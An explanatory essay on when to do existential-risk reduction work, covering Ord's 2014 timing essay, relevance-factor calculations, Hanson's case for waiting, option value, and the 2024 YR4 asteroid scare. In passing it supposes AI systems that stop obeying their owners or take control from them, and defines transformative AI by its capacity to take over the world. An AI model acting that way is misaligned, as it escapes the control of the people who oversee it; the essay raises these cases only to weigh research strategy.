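# Early or Late: When to Do the Work of Reducing Existential Risk

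## What is the question, and why does the date of the work matter?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The most discussed examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People working to reduce these risks expect the effort to last for decades, so they have to decide what to do now and what to leave for later. People who do the work later will know more about the danger, but those who start now can train and recruit others, and can redirect a young field before it has gone far in a wrong direction. A year of someone's work may therefore be worth much more in one decade than in another, depending on the kind of work.

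The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), and its key requirement is that the damage be permanent. By Bostrom's account, a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but neither would count, because humanity could eventually recover. Similarly, a riverside town can rebuild after a flood that ruins every ground floor, but not after one that carries off the land under the houses.

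Direct work is work on a particular risk itself. In the town, it means raising the riverbank. In AI safety, it might mean looking for a way to make a system pursue the goals its designers intended. Capacity building expands or improves later work by giving it better direction or more skills, people or money. The townspeople build capacity when they train a flood crew or persuade the council to set a yearly budget for the riverbanks. Much of the literature calls direct work "object-level" and capacity building "meta-level".

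The same piece of work can be both direct work and capacity building. A paper that solves part of a safety problem is direct work. If it also persuades a few professors that the problem is respectable, and they have their students work on it, the paper builds capacity too. The terms therefore describe the effects of work, which can't be reliably judged from a person's job title.

### Why labour cannot be stored

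A donor who invests money and waits a long time can end up with far more to give. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours calculates that $1,000 in the stock market, growing at 5% a year, becomes about $17 million after 200 years.

A worker who does nothing ends up with less. An hour not worked is gone. Suppose ten researchers each have twenty years before some deadline. They have 200 person-years between them, but only ten in any calendar year, and they can't leave the first nineteen years empty and then do 200 person-years of research in the twentieth. A foundation with $200 million could hold all of it until the last year. (Whether it would find enough good people to hire in that year is another matter.)

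People can carry labour forward only by turning it into something else, and there are three main ways to do this. The first is to earn money and save it. Toby Ord, whose essay is discussed below, estimates that savings earning a few percent above inflation would buy twice as much labour two or three decades later. At 3% a year, the doubling takes about 23 years. But this assumes that real wages stay flat. If they rise by 1% a year, the savings buy about 1.6 times the original labour after 25 years, instead of 2.1 times. The second way is to learn something. A researcher who spends two years on a statistics degree recovers that time through better work afterwards, provided she stays in the field and it still needs statistics. The third is to recruit. A month spent persuading a student to enter the field may lead to a thirty-year career or to nothing.

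All three are themselves work. Someone who concludes that it is too early to research a given risk still has to decide what to do now, and the options are mostly forms of capacity building. She could work on an unrelated good cause in the meantime, but a person committed to reducing existential risk is usually choosing which kind of work to do in each period rather than whether to work at all.

Two related questions are easy to mistake for this one. MacAskill (2020) asks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* whether our era is unusually influential, meaning that resources spent directly today do more expected good than they would at other times. Trammell (2020) asks in *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history* whether donors should give now or invest and give later. The questions overlap somewhat, since MacAskill counts time spent recruiting other altruists as a kind of investment.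 But a graduate who is certain that this century matters more than any other, and who has no savings to invest, might still not know whether to spend the next ten years on research or on building up the field.

### Ord's essay of 2014

The question got its present form from a short essay by Ord, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, dated 3 July 2014. The essay describes five effects that make the value of work depend on when people do it. Ord was a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. The essay's purpose was partly practical, because effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, were choosing careers and advising others on theirs.

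The first effect is *nearsightedness*. People see a risk and its remedies less clearly the further off the risk is, so later work is better aimed. *Course setting* means finding out which direction a field should take and moving it there, and the sooner this happens, the more of the later work benefits. *Self-improvement* (here, not of AI systems) is a lasting gain in what a person or an organisation can do, such as a degree or a better-run office, and its benefits last longer if it comes early. *Growth* means using labour or money now to have more labour or money later. *Serial depth* is the number of stages that people must complete one after another, however many people are available, and a long enough sequence has to begin well ahead of the deadline.

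Of the five effects, only nearsightedness is a reason to wait, and the other four are reasons to act early. But they don't apply equally to every kind of work, so the answer may not be simply to do as much as possible early. Nearsightedness matters a lot for direct work, because a researcher who spends ten years on one remedy for one risk may turn out to have chosen the wrong remedy or the wrong risk. It matters much less for what Ord calls general-purpose resources (money, influence and committed people), which can go to whichever risk turns out to matter. Course setting, self-improvement and growth are all reasons to build capacity early. Serial depth is instead a reason to start the research itself early, though it is the effect Ord was least certain about.

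Ord recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, then shifting the emphasis to research on specific risks in later decades. Career advice would change accordingly. People entering the field at the start might best help to build the movement or set its course. Later entrants might gather flexible resources, and those who came later still would do specialist technical work.

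Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Labour spent now on growth, or on finding a better direction, could plausibly produce ten times as much value, though Ord does not quite say what this is compared with. If both comparisons are with an hour of research done later, then an hour spent today on growth is worth more than a hundred times as much as an hour spent today on specific research. Ord offers no data for either figure, and a ratio that large should not rest on two guesses. But the conclusion that timing matters doesn't need so large a ratio, since a factor of two or three would be reason enough to rearrange a career.

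The conclusion can hold even if direct work is worth more now than later. Ord writes of moving each type of labour to the time where it has a comparative advantage, a term from the economics of trade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of direct work is worth 5 units in this decade and 4 in the next, while an hour of capacity building is worth 9 in this decade and 3 in the next. Both kinds of work are better done early, but a worker with one hour in each decade does best to build capacity now and do direct work later, for a total of 13. The opposite order gives 8, and direct work in both decades gives 9. Someone who wants research done now therefore has to show that it is worth more than the best other use of the same hours, not just that it loses value through delay.

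### The dates behind the advice

Ord's recommendation relied on a forecast of when AI would become dangerous. Ord cited a survey by colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median expert put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most cited researchers in the field, the median was 2050. That left something like 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI would arrive. Ord also thought there was quite plausibly more existential risk in the 22nd century than in the 21st. A long gap favors capacity building because it makes the problem hard to foresee, which counts against direct work, and because it gives recruits decades to bring in others and savings decades to grow. A shorter gap would weaken both reasons.

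The survey was reasonable to cite in 2014, but it was not strong evidence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they sent the questionnaire to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies (Ord gives 174). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and told respondents to assume that no major disruption would halt science. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. The figure of 2050 is based on 29 replies from a list of the hundred most cited authors.

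A single median date also leaves out how unsure the respondents were. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. So the typical respondent saw about a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2022. That was eight years after Ord's essay, within the decade for which Ord recommended an emphasis on capacity building. If human-level AI had arrived by then, much of the direct work would have come too late.

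Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, took up this weakness the following year in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Cotton-Barratt argued that uncertainty about the date is itself a reason to do more direct work soon, because if the risk comes early, few people will have had time to work on it and each extra contribution will count for more. In a note added to the institute's copy of his essay, Ord calls this a major additional reason for early direct work and says the effect can be large.

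The concession was more than a change of emphasis. Ord's original essay had already allowed for some early research. It might show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject, or help with fundraising, and a movement that stayed abstract for too long would be hard to hold together. But in every such case, Ord said, the reason for doing the research early was its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth. This is a little inconsistent with serial depth, which Ord had presented as a reason to begin the research for its own sake. It also makes the view hard to test against experience, since anyone can reclassify successful early research as capacity building afterwards. Cotton-Barratt's argument gives a different kind of reason to do some of the research now, which is that the solution itself may be needed soon.

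Ord's advice was also limited to "the next decade", which, counted from July 2014, ended in 2024. Even a reader who accepted every step of the essay and the survey's median forecast should by now expect the balance to be moving towards direct work. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord called for a balanced portfolio of approaches to AI because its timing remains so uncertain. He agreed that work that prepares for AI arriving early has special advantages, because it is more concrete and fewer people are doing it.

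## Why might work be worth more the later it is done?

The case for waiting rests on nearsightedness, the only one of Ord's five effects that favours later work. In steps, the argument is:

1. A risk lies years or decades ahead, so people can do a given hour of work on it early or late.
2. Early on, they know less about which risk matters most, which part of it is dangerous and what would help.
3. Direct work is valuable only if it suits the danger that actually arrives, and nobody can turn it into a different kind of work afterwards.
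4. People close to the danger will know more, and will still have time to use what they know.
5. Other things being equal, then, an hour of direct work is worth more the later it comes.

The third premise limits the argument to direct work. A proof that a certain design is safe is worth little if nobody builds that design, whereas money remains useful when opinions about the risks change. The fourth premise is open to doubt, because some of the knowledge may turn up only if somebody looks for it early, and a danger that arrives without notice leaves no late period in which to use it. The phrase "other things being equal" is Ord's, and he immediately adds that they aren't. The conclusion compares one hour of one kind of work at two dates, which isn't enough to decide how to spend this year.

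### How early work goes to waste

Ord imagines a person who believes AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that some other risk was more pressing, which would make her technical results almost useless. She may have chosen the right risk but the wrong part of it. Or she may have chosen the wrong remedy, if regulating AI research would have done more good than any technical fix. Ord faults her for leaving so much to luck when she could have done the same work later with better information, not for failing to be omniscient.

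She may also be right about the risk and the remedy and still add little, because mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Even experts find this hard to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that it became increasingly certain over time that somebody would have developed it. The AI company Conjecture disagreed. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) points out that few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning and that they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so a step that seems obvious to one expert may not be obvious to the rest. The dispute was about whether safety research had sped up AI, but anyone considering early safety work also has to judge what others would do without them. People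 who find a step obvious will probably overestimate the chance that someone else would take it.

Duplication is also a smaller loss than working on the wrong risk, because duplicated work still has some value. If she solves in 2020 what others would have solved in 2030, the world has the solution ten years earlier, and those others can work on something else.

Finally, later tools may make the work faster. If a problem takes 1,000 hours today but would take 600 with the software and methods of twenty years from now, an hour of work today achieves 60% as much as an hour then. In AI safety, the later tool may be AI itself. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, the AI researcher Adam Gleave expected that much more powerful AI techniques would be available for safety work as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) came closer, according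 to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*.

### Multiplying the losses

Cotton-Barratt represents nearsightedness with a single number, n, which stands for how relevant an extra unit of work is if someone does it now instead of shortly before the danger. He doesn't break n down, but the different kinds of waste suggest a way to do so:

n = (chance of the right risk) × (chance of the right approach) × (chance that nobody else would do it) × (efficiency compared with later)

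"Approach" here covers both the part of the risk and the remedy. Suppose the researcher has a 50% chance of having picked the right risk and a 50% chance of having picked the right approach. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that nobody else would do the work, and that she is 60% as efficient without the later tools. Then n = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, so 1,000 early hours do as much good, on average, as 90 late ones.

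None of these doubts is extreme, yet together they take away more than nine tenths of the value. So Ord's guess that early research may be worth "less than a tenth" of late research doesn't require much pessimism about any one thing. But the match is no evidence for his guess, since it's easy to pick four plausible numbers that multiply to a tenth. It's just as easy to pick others:

| Assumptions | Right risk | Right approach | Nobody else | Efficiency | Value of an early hour |
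|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Each number 0.2 higher | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Each number 0.2 lower | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.014 |
| Risk known for certain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Danger only a few years away | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 |

Changing every estimate by 0.2, which is well within reasonable disagreement, lowers the result from about a third to about a seventieth.

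The starting example also overstates the value of late work, because the late worker may be wrong too. Suppose she has a 90% chance of choosing the right risk, an 80% chance of choosing the right approach and an 80% chance of doing work that nobody else would do. Her hour is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58, of a perfectly aimed one. The early hour is worth 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about a sixth, of hers. Ord compares early work with real work done later, so this is the ratio to compare with his figure of a tenth.

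Simply multiplying the factors also requires them to be independent, and they probably aren't. Someone who understands the dangers well enough to pick the right risk is more likely than average to pick the right approach to it. If her chance of picking the right approach, given the right risk, is 80%, n rises from 0.09 to 0.14. But good approaches also attract other people. If there is only a 30% chance that nobody else would do the work when the approach is right, n falls to 0.045. The last two factors are also related, because a tool that makes a problem easy to solve also makes it likely that somebody will solve it. The problems that others would leave alone may be the ones that later tools don't help with much, so an hour spent on them early loses little efficiency. Estimating each factor on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone well makes the product correct whether or not the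 factors are independent, though the estimates are harder to make.

The multiplication also assumes that work on the wrong problem is worth nothing. In the starting example, three quarters of the hours go to the wrong risk or the wrong approach. If each of those hours still has a tenth of the value of a late hour, perhaps because the researcher learned something useful elsewhere, the total rises from 0.09 to 0.165. But early work can also do harm. The economist Robin Hanson, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), worries that if many people publicly warn about AI long before it is an acute problem, everyone else will have learned to dismiss the warnings as fearmongering by the time they are true. Such a mistake has negative value, which the multiplication doesn't account for.

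### Is the ratio really ten to one?

Nobody has measured how much more later work is worth. Ord's 2014 estimate that direct work was then worth a tenth as much as later work is a judgement about risks he thought were 25 to 35 years away. To become ten times as valuable over that period, an hour of work has to gain about 7 to 10% in value a year, which is faster than savings usually grow. If the growth were steady, the penalty for working early would shrink as the danger approached. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Over the twelve years from 2026 to 2038, growth of 7 to 10% a year would multiply the value of an hour by only two or three, so direct work today would be worth between a third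 and a half as much as later work. But understanding may come in jumps, in which case a yearly rate is a poor guide.

The closest thing to a second opinion is in Cotton-Barratt's report. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to compare n for two cases, AI that arrives within twenty years and AI that arrives in the five or so decades after that. The five answers were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The midpoints of the two periods are 35 years apart, so if relevance fell tenfold over 35 years, the answer should have been about ten, but the highest was 3. Perhaps these researchers thought most of the loss came in the first few years, so that work twenty years early was hardly better than work fifty years early, or perhaps they thought Ord's tenth was too low. We can't tell from five estimates that people gave without discussing them.

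In 2023 Christiano gave a figure close to Ord's, in a reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work closer to catastrophe, partly because safety research becomes much more useful as the risks become more immediate. He allowed that, in retrospect, really good safety work might not have started until researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly. He was arguing about the downsides of faster AI progress, not advising people on when to work, and he gave no data for the figure.

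Christiano added the qualification that the average gap may be smaller than tenfold. Suppose that late projects are worth 10 units each, that nine out of ten early projects are worth 1 and that the tenth is worth 30. Most early projects are then worth a tenth as much as late ones, but the average early project is worth 3.9, so the average gap is only about 2.6-fold. If early research is like this, its value depends heavily on whether anyone can spot the exceptional project in advance. A funder who can spot it should pay for that project now and leave the other nine.

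### Which work is most exposed, and which least

Early work is most likely to be wasted when it depends on many details of the present, as safety research on current machine learning methods does. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that such research is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI comes soon. If it comes late, the research's relevance depends largely on how long today's methods last. In the AI Impacts interviews, Shah, a safety researcher, put a 30 to 40% chance on AGI using "essentially current techniques", and Gleave put 10 to 20% on AGI coming only from small variations of them. If a researcher is certain that AI is the right risk, and we keep the two factors of 0.6 from the starting example, her work on current techniques has an n of about 0.11 to 0.14 on Shah's figures and 0.04 to 0.07 on Gleave's.

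Gleave was more optimistic about ideas than about techniques. He thought it 40 to 50% likely that researchers at the time could have understood a PhD thesis describing AGI without too much work. That suggests theory that doesn't depend on the details of one kind of system is more likely to stay relevant, although theory can be too general to help with any real system.

Political work has a similar problem. Ord (2026) compares transformative AI arriving in 2028 and in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and technologies would be much the same. By 2035 there would have been two more presidential elections, a crash might have wiped out some of today's leading companies, and American limits on chip exports might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. He points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large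 language models and no transformers, the type of network behind them. Ord concludes that people who take the later dates seriously should be less excited about approaches that suit only today's conditions, be more open to approaches that couldn't work now, and spend less time on the daily AI news.

Developing detailed plans that use only techniques available now, however, is most valuable if AI comes soon, according to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Because such a plan depends on current techniques, it would be useful in 2027 but useless in 2045.

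General-purpose resources, such as money and political influence, lose the least value when acquired early. The first two factors in the formula don't reduce the value of an hour of fundraising, because the fundraiser doesn't have to know which risk or which approach will matter. Even if 40% of the money would have come in without her, the hour keeps 0.6 of its value, compared with 0.09 for the hour of research.

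Flexibility gives only partial protection. Money can be moved between problems, but it can lose value before anyone spends it. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AI comes soon, thanks to its investments in leading AI companies. If AI comes later, a slump might have destroyed much of that wealth, or other firms might have overtaken the ones the community invested in. Money can also be hard to turn into work. On Forethought's account, there would be too little time before a 2027 deadline to train enough researchers to make good use of tens of billions of dollars, while by 2045 the field might be crowded, or the most important decisions might be taking place in China. Political influence can help with any risk, but it usually depends on particular people staying in office, and a friendly minister can lose an election. Skills and committed people are less exposed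 to markets and elections, but people change their minds and leave.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson goes further than Ord and applies the argument to most AI safety work. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he writes that he sees little point in planning how to control AI systems long before we can see how they do concrete tasks where losing control would matter. He says that controlling systems in the past has usually depended on knowing such details. He also argues that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later. This second argument applies better to donors than to researchers, who can't save their working hours for later.

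Hanson is confident in waiting because he sees AI as an ordinary technology. He expects competing firms to sell systems of similar ability, the systems to improve gradually, and people to deal with most problems as they appear. He imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to where passengers were waiting, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army could do more damage, but owners and governments already face the risk that managers or generals will stop obeying them, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards against this mostly work.

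If this picture is right, early work has little to offer, because people can learn from each failure and fix the next system. But nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, which is permanent, so Hanson's method works against such a risk only if smaller failures come first, resemble the big one enough to teach the right lesson, and leave time to act. He expects all this because he expects gradual progress. He makes an exception for a scenario he calls "foom", in which a single system improves so suddenly that it overpowers everyone else. He told AI Impacts that people would then have to work early, since they couldn't know when their last chance was. If AI were sure to appear all at once, with an average wait of two hundred years, there would be a half-percent chance of it every year, including next year. If progress is smooth, the date might vary by only 10% either way, and people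 could safely leave the work for a long time.

In the same interview Hanson asked what would have happened if people in the year 1000 had tried to deal with social media addiction or nuclear war. He said it would have been absurd to build a field to study such things so early, and that people should build one only shortly before they need it. The example is persuasive because every factor in the formula is close to zero over a thousand years, so it shows very little about a gap of twenty years. Hanson accepted that the answer depends on how far away the problem is, and at the time he believed that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several.

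That forecast looks much less plausible now. Ord (2026) notes that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus cut their average estimate of the time until AGI from about fifty years to about five within a five-year period. Even Ege Erdil, a prominent supporter of long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Hanson's case for waiting until there are concrete designs to study holds up better, but researchers can now study powerful AI systems doing concrete tasks. Someone who accepts that case but rejects his forecast should want far more safety work today than in 2014, at least on problems that current designs share with their successors.

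Other researchers also expected later work to be more effective. Shah's newsletter on four of the AI Impacts interviews reports that all four interviewees (Christiano, Hanson, Gleave and Shah himself) were more hopeful about solving the problem later, when people would know more. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI Impacts had sought out researchers who were optimistic that AI safety would turn out well by default. Shah wrote that he agreed with almost all of Hanson's case, even though it was "(kind of)" an argument that he shouldn't be doing AI safety research at all.

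Waiting for designs is safe only if researchers can finish the remaining work after the designs appear and before the danger arrives. Christiano gave some reason for hope in his interview, where he said he thought researchers can usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Shah replied that AI risk may take longer because it isn't a clean problem, as nobody can yet state it formally without using intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". If Shah is right, a person who waits until ten years before the danger may have too little time left, even if she understands the danger much better by then.

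### What to do with the early hour

According to Shah, even Hanson thinks a few people, "say a hundred", should pay attention to the problem. They would also be useful under his own plan of starting work when the signs appear, because somebody has to watch for the signs. He would have other people study different possible futures or save their resources.

Since nobody can store hours, a researcher whose only alternative is to do nothing should do the research now. Even if an hour now is worth only 0.09 of a late hour, that is better than nothing. She also shouldn't wait for all the uncertainty to clear. Ord (2026) warns that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive probably won't clear up until the events are upon us, when there will be time for only the most hurried responses. Forethought adds that some work aimed at a distant date has to start now to be ready in time.

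A low relevance factor is a reason to spend an hour on something other than research, and it also determines how much late work the alternative must produce to be the better choice. If n is 0.09, an hour spent on training or recruiting does more good than an hour of research if it leads to at least five and a half extra minutes of late work. If the danger is close and n is 0.52, it has to lead to more than half an hour.

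## Does the missing knowledge arrive by waiting?

Some knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone looks for it. The people of the riverside town will find out how high the river rises next spring by living through the spring. They won't find out which stretch of the bank is hollow unless somebody digs or the bank gives way. Anyone who puts off direct work because she expects to know more later assumes that her missing knowledge is like the height of the river. She can check by asking whether people would have that knowledge in ten years if everyone who worries about the risk did nothing until then.

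People who wait to work on AI risk would gain some of the missing knowledge. By 2036 people will know which companies lead the industry and what kinds of system they sell, because the companies have to find out which designs work in order to make money. The companies have less reason to find out how a system would behave in a situation that has never come up, such as a real chance to take control from its owners. If nobody studies that, people may only find out when the situation arises.

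### What a delay is worth

The economic theory of when to delay a decision in order to learn more goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year. In this theory, delay is valuable only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn something before making it.

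The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmland would bring in 60 units in each of two periods. The forest would bring in 20 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to bring in 150, if its plants turn out to contain valuable genetic information, or 10, if they don't. Clearing it now yields 120, and keeping it for good yields 20 + 80, or 100, on average. A conventional analysis compares only these two figures, so clearing comes out ahead. But an owner who waits one period, and then clears the forest only if its value is low, gets 20 + (150 + 60) ÷ 2, or 125, on average. The quasi-option value is the 5 units gained by waiting instead of making the better of the two immediate choices.

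The gain from waiting is easily lost. If farmland brought in 70 a period instead of 60, clearing now would yield 140 and waiting only 130. Estimates from real cases are rare. In one that the OECD describes, for forests in Costa Rica, the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary factors such as the forest's value to the rest of the world.

Like clearing the forest, spending a year researching the wrong risk can't be undone. But the year also passes if the researcher waits, and the danger may arrive before she starts. The OECD similarly points out that governments that wait for better climate science avoid costs they could never recover, but that any warming in the meantime may be irreversible too.

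A simple example includes both kinds of loss. Suppose a researcher can give one year to reducing existential risk, either now or ten years from now, and will spend the other year in an ordinary job. There are two possible dangers, equally likely, and only one of them is real. Work on the wrong one is worth nothing. If she works now she has to guess, so her year is well aimed half the time. If she waits, a signal will point to one of the dangers, and it will be right with probability q. With probability s, there will still be time to act on it. Waiting therefore succeeds with probability q × s, and is the better choice when that is more than one half. (This leaves out the other losses in the relevance factor, such as duplicated work.)

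| Chance that the signal is right (q) | Waiting wins if the chance of being in time (s) is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, so never |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

If nobody produces any knowledge in the ten years, q is 0.5. The signal is then no better than a coin toss, and she can only lose by waiting.

Waiting is also harder to justify if she already has a good idea of the answer. If she is 80% sure which danger is real, q × s has to exceed 0.8, so a signal that is right 90% of the time is worth waiting for only if s is above 0.89. A signal that is right 70% of the time is useless to her, because she should stick to her first opinion even when the signal contradicts it.

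Waiting longer for a better signal can also lower her chance of doing useful work. Suppose that after five years q is 0.75 and s is 0.9, and that after fifteen years q is 0.95 and s is 0.5. Her chance is 68% if she waits five years but 48% if she waits fifteen, which is worse than guessing today.

### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a case where holding off worked very well. Astronomers discovered it on 27 December 2024 and soon saw that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, which is enough to cause severe damage to a local area but far too small to be an existential risk. The first official warning, IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025), put the chance of an impact at 1.3% on 29 January. (IAWN is the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observers around the world.)

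According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the chance of the asteroid hitting Earth reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. It was down to 0.004% by 24 February, when IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) came out. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the agency's estimate peaked at 2.8% and then fell to 0.001%.

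ESA says the estimated chance of impact usually rises and then collapses. At first, astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere in a long stretch of space on the day in question. If that stretch is 100 times as wide as Earth, and Earth lies inside it, the chance of a collision is roughly 1%. Better observations might shrink it to 33 times Earth's width. If Earth is still inside, the chance is now about 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Once the stretch no longer includes Earth, the chance is almost zero. The headline figure for this asteroid was highest the day before it halved, which could have misled anyone who followed only that figure.

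The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which advises on missions against asteroids, decided in early 2025 that it was too soon to recommend one and planned to reconsider around the end of April. The delay was sensible because it would take only about three months out of nearly eight years, and astronomers were likely to know much more by then. In the terms of the example, both q and s were high.

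But astronomers had to work to get this knowledge, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) describe in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. By the time of the January warning, the asteroid had become so faint that only larger telescopes could make useful measurements. The full moon then stopped observations for about a week. Most of the observations that ruled out an impact came from some of the largest telescopes on the ground, and observers shared their plans through IAWN to avoid duplicating work. Others searched old images and found the asteroid in one from two days before its discovery. (In 2004, archived images had ended a similar alarm about the asteroid Apophis within days.) In past decades, according to NASA (2025), astronomers would have missed such an object altogether or lost it before they could work out its orbit. The people who might have had to build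 a spacecraft could wait because astronomers were doing this work.

If observations had stopped on 18 February, the estimated chance of an impact would have stayed at 3%, with no prospect of learning more soon. NASA expected the asteroid to be too faint to observe from about the end of April 2025 until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact.

That might have been too late for some of the best remedies. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, say that a spacecraft able to fly alongside an asteroid typically takes at least five years to build. They were studying a possible collision with the Moon on the same date, which still had a chance of about 4% after astronomers had ruled out a collision with Earth. They judged it impractical to deflect the asteroid, partly because the spacecraft best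 suited to the job would have had to launch in late 2028. A spacecraft that smashed it to pieces could launch as late as April 2032. Waiting for certainty in June 2028 would therefore have ruled out some missions but not all. They suggested considering an earlier start to development, with "off-ramps" where the agencies could stop or put the spacecraft to another use if the danger passed.

The agencies never had to choose. In February 2026 astronomers observed the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope, two years before most people had expected it to be visible, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reported that the new data ruled out an impact. The asteroid will pass the Moon at about 22,900 km, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). Barbee and colleagues had expected a successful Webb observation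 to raise or lower the probability of impact without determining whether the asteroid would hit, so even specialists had underestimated how much one more observation would tell them.

### Why AI is harder to watch

Astronomers knew in January 2025 what sort of measurement would settle their question and roughly how long they had to make it. Nobody knows of a similar measurement for when transformative AI will arrive. Ord expects the uncertainty about its date to last until it is happening. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, so they can't say exactly when they entered the cloud. Similarly, people may still be arguing about whether AGI has arrived after it already has.

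Not knowing the date affects s more than q, because a researcher who waits can't be confident that she will still be in time. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, and that work done now would be in time whenever it came. Then s, the chance that a ten-year wait isn't too long, is about 60%, so waiting is better only if the signal is right at least 84% of the time. If the danger has a 10% chance of arriving each year, s falls to 35%, and even a perfect signal wouldn't justify the wait.

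Ord's claim is about when the danger will arrive, though, while nearsightedness is mostly about what the danger will look like and what would help. Uncertainty about these questions may shrink at different speeds. Researchers could learn a great deal from each new generation of AI systems about how such systems go wrong, and still have no idea whether the dangerous one is three years away or twenty. So it may be reasonable to put off a particular technical project for a year or two until the next systems can be studied, but much less reasonable to put off all direct work until forecasters agree on a date.

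### Doing some of the work to find out

The asteroid example also suggests a reply to the problem of nearsightedness. If people see a distant danger poorly, some of them should work on making it clearer, and some of that work is direct. Ord's exceptions for early research included this kind, which can show whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to focus on.

Suppose ten researchers each have one year of work to give and face the same two possible dangers as before, with s at 0.8. If they all work now, they produce five useful years on average. If they all wait and nobody investigates, they will still be guessing later and some will be too late, so they produce only 10 × 0.5 × 0.8, or four. Suppose instead that two of them spend this year finding out which danger is real, and that this raises q to 0.9. The other eight then produce 8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 5.8 useful years, even if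 the investigation has no other benefit. With four investigators and the same q, the total drops to 4.3, which is worse than having everyone guess now. In this example, the case for exploratory research is strong, but only for a small part of the field. The benefit is also lost if each of the ten assumes that someone else is investigating.

The example assumes that the investigators' findings change what the others do. Research has no value as information if it would lead to the same plan whatever it found. If the forest's low value were 65 instead of 10, for example, the forest would be worth more than the farmland either way, and the owner would gain nothing by learning its true value. Researchers who want to justify an early project as exploratory should therefore be able to say, before they start, which decision depends on the result. This would also stop them from relabelling any early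 project as exploration after it had succeeded.

One reader who commented on Ord's essay in July 2014 made a broader case for learning by doing, arguing that concrete research can teach people things that no amount of abstract theorising would. Software developers often try something small, see how it works and then decide what to do next, and philosophy students read Plato and Hobbes themselves instead of only reading about them. On this view, people who do some of the research discover questions they wouldn't have thought to ask, so they can't say in advance which decision the research will change. There is surely some truth in this, but it could excuse almost any project. The reader recommended only "a little bit of deep knowledge" of a topic, alongside broader, shallower knowledge. A researcher can probably get that from a project lasting a year or so, and it's hard to see how it would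 justify the ten years in Ord's example.

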